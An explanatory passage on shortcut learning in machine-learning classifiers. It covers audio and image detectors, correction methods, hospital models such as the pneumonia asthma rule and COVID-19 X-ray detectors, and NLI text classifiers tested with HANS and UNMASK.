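Kauffmann and colleagues also give an example of a cue that an ordinary heatmap can't show. A detector flagged manufacturing defects by measuring how far a photograph differed from photographs of flawless products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, with some relevance in the background. When they also divided the relevance between coarse shapes and fine detail, they found that the background relevance came mostly from fine detail. They then switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smooths out such detail. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the image quality had improved.

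BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose scientists worked on the study, warns that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every specialised model built on it.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies the idea of grouping explanations to sound. The method masks short segments of a clip to find which ones influence the classifier, and keeps only the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains in words. A language model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and the method reports the concepts that at least three of the six audio-language models agree on.

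To test it, they trained five classifiers on clips in which the target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They compared each classifier's results on clips with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of two percentages, the share of clips with the target sound and the share of clips without it that the classifier got right.

| Sound to recognise | Planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Reported concept that matches the cue |
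|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

Four classifiers had learned their planted cues, and the method clearly named the cue for three of them. For the fourth, the bird classifier, it reported only "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify the wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use its planted cue, a clock, and the method did not report it. The method also reported none of the planted cues for comparison classifiers trained on clips without them. It made other mistakes, such as describing applause as an "Explosion" and a small dog's high-pitched bark as "Sneezing".

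The clips without the cue were different recordings, not edited versions of the same ones, so something other than the cue may explain some of the differences in score. The comparison classifier for birds, which had not been trained on windy clips, also scored higher on them (0.845) than on clips without wind (0.762). The windy bird clips therefore seem to have been easier, which could explain almost half of the drop for birds. The comparison classifier for liquids scored 0.829 on both kinds of clip, which makes the large drop for liquids more convincing evidence of a shortcut.

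### Correcting a model once the cue is known

Developers can crop a source tag out of the training photographs or pad the photographs differently. But a retrained model may rely on another cue, as the newsgroup classifier did after the headers were removed, and some cues can't be cropped out. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares five methods of correcting an image classifier that has already learned a shortcut.

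Two of the methods retrain the classifier with more emphasis on images that break the correlation. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every combination of class and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives extra weight to the combinations with the largest errors.

Two methods called P-ClArC and RR-ClArC work on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Both first estimate a direction v in which images with the cue differ from images without it. P-ClArC then replaces an image's activations a with:

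h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here I is the identity matrix, v has length one and z is the average activation of images without the cue. The formula leaves the rest of the activation a unchanged but gives every image the same value in direction v, so later layers can no longer use that value to distinguish images. This can also remove useful information if the cue and the proper evidence overlap. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to changes in direction v.

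Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the classifier's answer to "smiling" but the face still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data, labelled "not smiling".

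The study tested these methods on nine versions of five datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them, averaged over the combinations of class and cue so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. For the first four methods, the researchers supplied correct labels for the cue.

| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
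| Smiling, cue: watermark opacity | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, cue: gender | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Cancer in tissue, cue: hospital's colour cast | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, cue: size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the best average in six of the nine cases, but it didn't help with the tissue images in the table, where accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Its teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data rather than a person, and a developer with a real shortcut problem would probably not have such a model. One of the study's two authors also helped to develop CFKD. The results are promising, but they don't establish that CFKD would work as well with a human teacher.

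The other four methods need to know which images contain the cue. When the researchers used SpRAy to identify them, it produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It was accurate for a simple set of artificial images in which the cue was background brightness. For the watermark on faces, a cue much like the source tag, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew most groups by hand, which would have been harder if they had not known which cue to look for.

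Even choosing the best settings for a correction is difficult when few images break the correlation. In eight of the nine cases, a rare combination had eight images for training and two for validation, which is where developers compare settings. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so chance can easily decide which setting looks best.

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, try to reduce the work of labelling. An expert writes a short description of each class. The method divides the influential parts of a heatmap into regions, and a model that can process both images and text uses the description to judge whether each region is relevant. The developers then retrain the classifier with a loss that penalises both wrong answers and sensitivity to irrelevant regions:

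Loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

In the first term, yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the classifier gives that class. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if pixel i lies in an irrelevant region and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a small change to that pixel would affect the predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

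One experiment used knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy training knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge, accuracy on the worst combination of class and tag rose by 16 percentage points on average, without a loss of overall accuracy. With the newer GPT-5, it rose by 20 points. Training on equally sized groups raised it even more but substantially lowered overall accuracy. No correction method has been best on every dataset. For example, DFR did not help with the knees or with a set of skin images, although it had the best result on the tissue images in the reproducibility study.

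Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to compare heatmaps before and after the correction. In 86% of cases, the participants found the later heatmaps closer to what they expected. This shows that the new heatmaps are more plausible, which is unsurprising after training that penalised sensitivity to irrelevant regions. The higher accuracy on the worst combination is better evidence that the classifier relied less on the tag. The method works best when the cue occupies its own part of the image, as a tag or a bandage does. A colour cast also covers the diseased tissue, so a mask can't penalise sensitivity to the cast without also penalising sensitivity to the tissue.

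## Hospital models that learned how patients were treated or scanned

Hospital data reflect the decisions of doctors and radiographers as well as the illnesses of their patients. A model meant to judge how ill patients are can therefore learn how the hospital treats or scans them. This happened with a model that predicted pneumonia deaths and with a series of COVID-19 detectors. The cues these models learned were already in the hospital data, unlike the artificial hospital tags that researchers add to X-rays for experiments.

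In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one of the project's datasets, they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a single weight. AUC here is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

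The project also tried a less accurate system that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that acted on the rule would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

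The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew ways to fix the asthma pattern, such as removing the asthma feature, but they worried about patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, which would lead a network to rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could find the asthma weight and change it.

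### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a *generalised additive model* (GAM). A GAM gives each feature its own curve, which turns the feature's value into a number of points, and then adds up the points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability p of death. β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The function g converts the probability into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that points can be added without pushing the probability outside the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

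Some features matter only in combination, so the researchers used an extended version called GA²M, which adds terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pair term as a coloured grid. The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best ones. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can look at all 56 terms.

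Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, or −2.20 points, and the asthma term subtracts 0.30. A patient with asthma whose other terms add up to zero then has −2.50 points, or a 7.6% risk of death. A doctor can redraw the term so that asthma adds 0.30 without changing the rest of the model, and the same patient then has −1.90 points and a risk of 13.0%.

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built models for a larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

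| Model | AUC for pneumonia deaths | AUC for readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many small models, are hard to read. The GA²M beat both on pneumonia and roughly tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, slightly more than the GA²M did, so choosing the readable model meant losing little accuracy here.

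The GA²M's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, a pattern the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier care and more of it, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the terms. Other curves reflected what doctors had chosen to measure. Most patients had a blood urea value of zero because nobody had ordered the test or because staff assumed the result was normal. The model lowered these patients' predicted risk, presumably because doctors skip the test for people who look well.

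### A true pattern that answers the wrong question

The asthma rule is a more awkward case than the snow behind the wolves because it was true of real patients and would have stayed true in any hospital that treated them the same way. Learning it therefore improves a model's accuracy on held-out data. Suppose that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. The records contain only the 8% and the 11%, which are the right numbers for forecasting next year's deaths if practice doesn't change. But deciding whom to send home requires the missing 20% figure.

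Asthma has an obvious bearing on pneumonia, and a doctor would want the model to consider it, so it isn't a spurious cue in the strict sense. The model was wrong about the direction of its effect, and only for this use. Deleting the term therefore only partly fixes the model, because it makes asthma patients look average when their risk outside hospital is much higher. Redrawing the term is better, but the new value has to come from medical knowledge because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random just to collect cleaner data.

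Retraining without the asthma feature might not work either, because a correlated feature such as wheezing could take its place. In the newsgroup classifier, the names of frequent posters replaced the headers in the same way. Editing the trained model, where the asthma term stays visible, is safer.

### COVID-19 detectors trained on separate sources

In 2020 many researchers published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated how such detectors worked in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They trained their own networks the same way and, according to Physics World, eventually audited hundreds of variants. They used two datasets, each combining two sources.

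| | Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Source of other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays of 262 patients, taken from publications and websites | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients at one US hospital |
| Dataset II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays of 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays of 63,939 patients at one hospital in the same region |

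Dataset I resembled the data used for the published detectors. Its two labels came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated the labels perfectly. Dataset II was meant to be cleaner, but its sources still differed in period and scanning practice. The beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the BIMCV X-rays and 4.7% of the PadChest X-rays.

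DeGrave and colleagues found that the networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the same sources, with an AUC of 0.992 for those trained on Dataset I and 0.995 for those trained on Dataset II. When each network classified the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance.

The researchers checked two other possible causes of this fall. Simpler models had the same gap, which suggests that model complexity did not cause it. X-rays that end up in publications may also show clearer signs of disease than those of patients who merely tested positive, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. Differences between the sources are therefore the best explanation, though these checks don't identify which ones.

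To find them, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with a method called *expected gradients*, which gives pixel i of X-ray x the score:

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

The method picks a comparison X-ray x′ at random, here from the training patients without COVID-19, and blends it with x in a random proportion α. It measures how steeply the network's output f changes with pixel i in the blend, and multiplies this by how much the pixel differs between the two X-rays. E is the average over many such draws.

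The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show the left or right side of the body, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. They also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19.

The researchers then generated counterfactual images. They trained one network, G, to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked like they came from the positive source, and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish the results from real X-rays, which pushed G and F to produce realistic images. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and x kept each altered X-ray close to its original, because F had to restore the original from it. G and F changed the cloudiness of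 the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but they also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

These images show differences between the two sources that a detector could use. DeGrave and colleagues then ran the actual detectors on the altered X-rays, and the detectors reliably gave the opposite answer. But the lungs and the markers had changed together, so this test could not show which change was responsible.

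### Swapping the markers

Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images. As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. The probabilities in the table follow from the paper's log odds, and the last column follows from its p-values.

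| Edit | Log odds before and after | Probability of COVID-19 before and after | Random edits with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | 0.0001% → about 50% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | −11.24 → −4.77 | 0.001% → 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

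The edits confirm that the detectors used the markers and the position of the shoulders. But with a cut-off at 50%, none of these three edits would have changed the diagnosis, although the second came very close. The random patches show only that the effect was unusual for that X-ray, not how large it would be for other patients. The fall in AUC at other hospitals is the better guide to how much such cues mattered overall.

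Even that fall may understate the problem. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. A shortcut based on these features would still work in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the detectors' performance, which is plausible, though they did not measure that share directly.

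Few patients seem to have been affected. In June 2021 Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty detectors, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests.

Better data collection can prevent some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, tested COVID-19 datasets with models that each detect one kind of shortcut. It found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

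### Reading a curve and reading a heatmap

The GA²M's asthma term shows a doctor whether asthma raises or lowers the model's prediction, and by how much, for every patient at once. A heatmap shows only where the influential pixels lie in one X-ray, so a highlighted upper corner might mean that the model relies on the marker, the shoulder or the brightness of the border. DeGrave and colleagues had to know what radiologists look for and how the sources differed before they could choose what to edit.

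*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space (2025)* describes evidence that networks can exploit traces in medical images that are not obvious to people, and that attributes such as sex, age and race can act as unintended predictors of disease. A heatmap of such a network might highlight ordinary lung tissue, and even an experienced radiologist would have no reason to object.

A GAM is readable because its features have names and fixed meanings. The same pixel may show a rib in one X-ray and a lung in the next, so hospitals shouldn't necessarily replace image networks with GAMs. Large GAMs are also hard to read in full. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues examined only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients, so a dangerous curve could go unnoticed. And although the asthma term showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, people who knew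 how the hospitals worked had to explain why.

### How common these shortcuts are

Current models still learn shortcuts from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a detector can recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. Six more recent models that learned from images and text together also did better on X-rays with drains.

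In their own test of one of these, MedCLIP, the researchers found a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812. But the drain labels were unreliable. Of five X-rays the researchers looked at, three were labelled as having no drain but did have one.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) selected training X-rays so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and most of the others did not. On test X-rays where drain and disease went together, a standard network had an AUC of 0.995. Where they did not, its AUC was 0.226, so it usually rated a healthy patient with a drain as more likely to be ill than a sick patient without one. Models built on large pretrained image networks did better but still relied on the drain.

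Kina and Petersen adjust the scores instead of the network. They recalibrate the scores of patients with and without drains as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without are ill, an accurate model with no other evidence would score them 0.75 and 0.25. Recalibrating to a common rate of 50% changes both scores to 0.50. This brought the AUC to 0.73 on both kinds of test X-ray, so the network had also learned real signs of disease. The method requires a record of whether each new patient has a drain.

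Models can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) edited real chest X-rays to add a single finding, such as fluid in the lungs, and compared models' predictions before and after. All four existing models they tested changed their predictions for diseases that had not been added. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for all the other findings.

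The editing tool often enlarged the heart as well, so some of the changed predictions may have been correct. But an enlarged heart doesn't explain why adding fluid changed the prediction for hernia. Training on edited X-rays largely removed the effect and improved accuracy. However, the new model tended to miss one disease when another was present, because each edited X-ray had only one added finding.

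Cancer models have a problem closer to the asthma rule. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, from March 2026, describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. Models that seemed to detect a mutation in a gene called BRAF from microscope images could instead rely on another tumour feature that often accompanies it. The association is real, but accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested the models only among patients with that other feature. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while the tumour grade that pathologists already assign gave about 75% alone.

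General-purpose models can do well on medical tests without using the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Microsoft researchers removed the images from medical questions, and leading models of the time, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. The questions therefore contained other clues, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can read a scan.

Kina and Petersen call shortcut learning "widespread" in medical imaging, and the examples are not limited to chest X-rays. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) mentions skin cancer models that associate plasters with harmless moles, because the plasters in the training photographs appeared mostly beside such moles. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models.

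Nobody yet knows what share of medical models rely on shortcuts, because researchers tend to test for cues they already suspect, and some, like Kina and Petersen, deliberately strengthen the cue's correlation with the label. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

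## Text classifiers that relied on negation and shared words

Just as the hospital models learned from the decisions of doctors and radiographers, text classifiers can pick up the habits of the people who write their training examples. Researchers found this in *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral).

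The intended task is to compare what a premise and a hypothesis mean. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". This entails the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". A hypothesis that she is supporting her family is neutral, because the premise neither entails nor contradicts it.

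### Two shortcuts in the training data

That example comes from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Its creators showed photo captions to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A quick way to contradict a caption is to negate it, and Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" strongly indicated contradiction. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every SNLI hypothesis that contains "nobody is" is labeled contradiction. The word "cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs.

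Gururangan and colleagues measured how much such habits reveal by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it got about 53%, compared with about 35%. Exceptions to the negation pattern are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training examples. As with the waterbirds on land, a model could get them all wrong and lose very little overall accuracy.

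The other shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that this gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". They found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that supported the assumption and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis didn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by treating the negation as a sign of contradiction, without giving up the assumption about shared words.

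McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models relied on shared words. It has 30,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as assuming that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. A model that assumed this would wrongly conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.

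The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large amount of general text. BERT was 84% accurate on ordinary MultiNLI test examples. On HANS, all four models were almost always right about the entailments, but they mostly got less than 10% of the other pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Crowd workers were 76% accurate on HANS, but they did about equally well on the entailments and the other pairs, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same shortcut.

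Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data largely solved the problem for most of the models. But when McCoy and colleagues left out passive sentences that were entailments, BERT got every such sentence wrong in the test. It had probably learned another shortcut from the remaining passive examples, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

Larger language models can also pick up misleading cues from small training sets. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. Adding a wrong suggestion to the test cases lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. The model may already have tended to follow suggestions before this training, which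 could explain some of the drop.

### A cue in the data and a cue in use

The hypothesis-only classifier shows that a model could do fairly well without the premise, but not that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, a more extensively trained relative of BERT. The model was 70% accurate on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

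Researchers chose 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, but left the hypothesis as it was. One rewrite moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, so that a hypothesis about riding an ox in a desert became true. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would repeat its old answer. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for changes from neutral to entailment. It therefore often used the premise, even though the training data contained the shortcut. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and found that reliance on such cues varied with the task and dataset.

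A low score on HANS can reflect a missing skill as well as a shortcut, because HANS requires understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably". Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a large version of RoBERTa got 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS right, compared with 93.6% of the non-entailments from MultiNLI that also shared most of their words.

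Joshi and colleagues also object to treating negation like an irrelevant word. They define two probabilities for a cue and a label y:

- Necessity = P(the label would no longer be y if the cue changed | the cue is present and the label is y)
- Sufficiency = P(the label would become y if the cue were added | the cue is absent and the label is not y)

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, because changing or adding it doesn't make the review more or less favourable. Negation has high necessity, because removing "not" often changes the correct label, but low sufficiency, because "not" alone doesn't make a contradiction. Negation is therefore relevant to the label, as asthma was to pneumonia, so it isn't a spurious cue in the strict sense. A classifier takes a shortcut when it treats negation as enough to decide the label.

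### How UNMASK looks for cues and tests them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) introduced a method that searches for such cues automatically and then tests whether a model uses them. GPT-4o first looks at batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair. For example, one rule is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never", "no" and "didn't".

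Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules from 5,000 MultiNLI examples. UNMASK then discarded duplicates and faulty code, leaving 172 rules.

The next stage tests which rules go with a label. UNMASK looks for associations in 70% of the examples and keeps only those that reappear in the other 30%. It also corrects for the number of tests, since 172 rules and three labels give 516 combinations, some of which would look significant by chance. It measures the strength of an association with the *odds ratio*:

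OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of examples with the label when the rule is true, and p₀ is the share when it is false. Contradictions make up 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis and about 28% of the pairs without one (calculated from the published figures). The odds are about 1.13 and 0.39, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86.

Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives the 2.86 figure for "never", but their detailed results give it for the whole list of 21 words. Either way, the number describes the training data and would be the same for a model that didn't use "never", so it can't show that BERT relies on the word.

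UNMASK therefore runs a quick screen on each of the ten highest-scoring rules, using examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, such as entailments with a negation word. If the model predicts contradiction more often for these than for comparable examples without the cue, the rule goes on to the final test. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. But examples with negation might be harder for other reasons, so the screen doesn't prove that the cue caused the errors.

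For the final test, GPT-4o edits sentence pairs to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The rule's code checks that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the intended answer. UNMASK then measures the change in the model's probability for the label associated with the cue:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair)

If BERT gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 before the edit and 0.87 after it, the change is −8 percentage points. UNMASK confirms a rule if the average drop exceeds 3 points and is statistically significant. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test on three separately trained copies of each model and reached the same verdicts each time.

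| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change on BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
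| Word such as "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
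| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, but negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model |

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Both models learned from the same data, so the three rules confirmed only for BERT are good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a correlation in its training data.

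The rule with the highest odds ratio failed the test, which Ravuru and Srivastava use to show that a strong correlation need not lead to reliance. This result is weaker evidence. The average change on BERT was larger than for two of the confirmed rules, and the test had only 27 edited pairs, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this cue too.

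### What the edits change, and what the search misses

One of the edits shows how hard it is to remove only the cue. A hypothesis stated that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The rule's code no longer detects a negation, since "cannot" isn't on its list, but the sentence is still negative. GPT-4o also deleted "all" twice from the premise, and the edit removed four of the ten cues at once. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. Researchers who edit the prompts of language models face the same difficulty.

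An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found 5 that did not clearly keep the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If all five had turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect model's average probability of contradiction would fall by up to 10 points, which is about the size of the changes measured for the contradiction rules. The true effect is probably smaller, because the five were borderline cases. RoBERTa's output also changed little on some of the same edits, which suggests that altered labels don't explain BERT's results. Control edits that changed the sentences just as much but kept the cue would have helped settle this, as the random patches did for the COVID-19 detectors.

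UNMASK can test only the cues that GPT-4o suggests and can express as a rule. Topic and writing style are hard to express this way. GPT-4o's rediscovery of negation and shared words is also less impressive because both shortcuts were well known years before its release and may have appeared in its training data. But the suggestions don't depend entirely on GPT-4o. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced it with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that model proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten rules.

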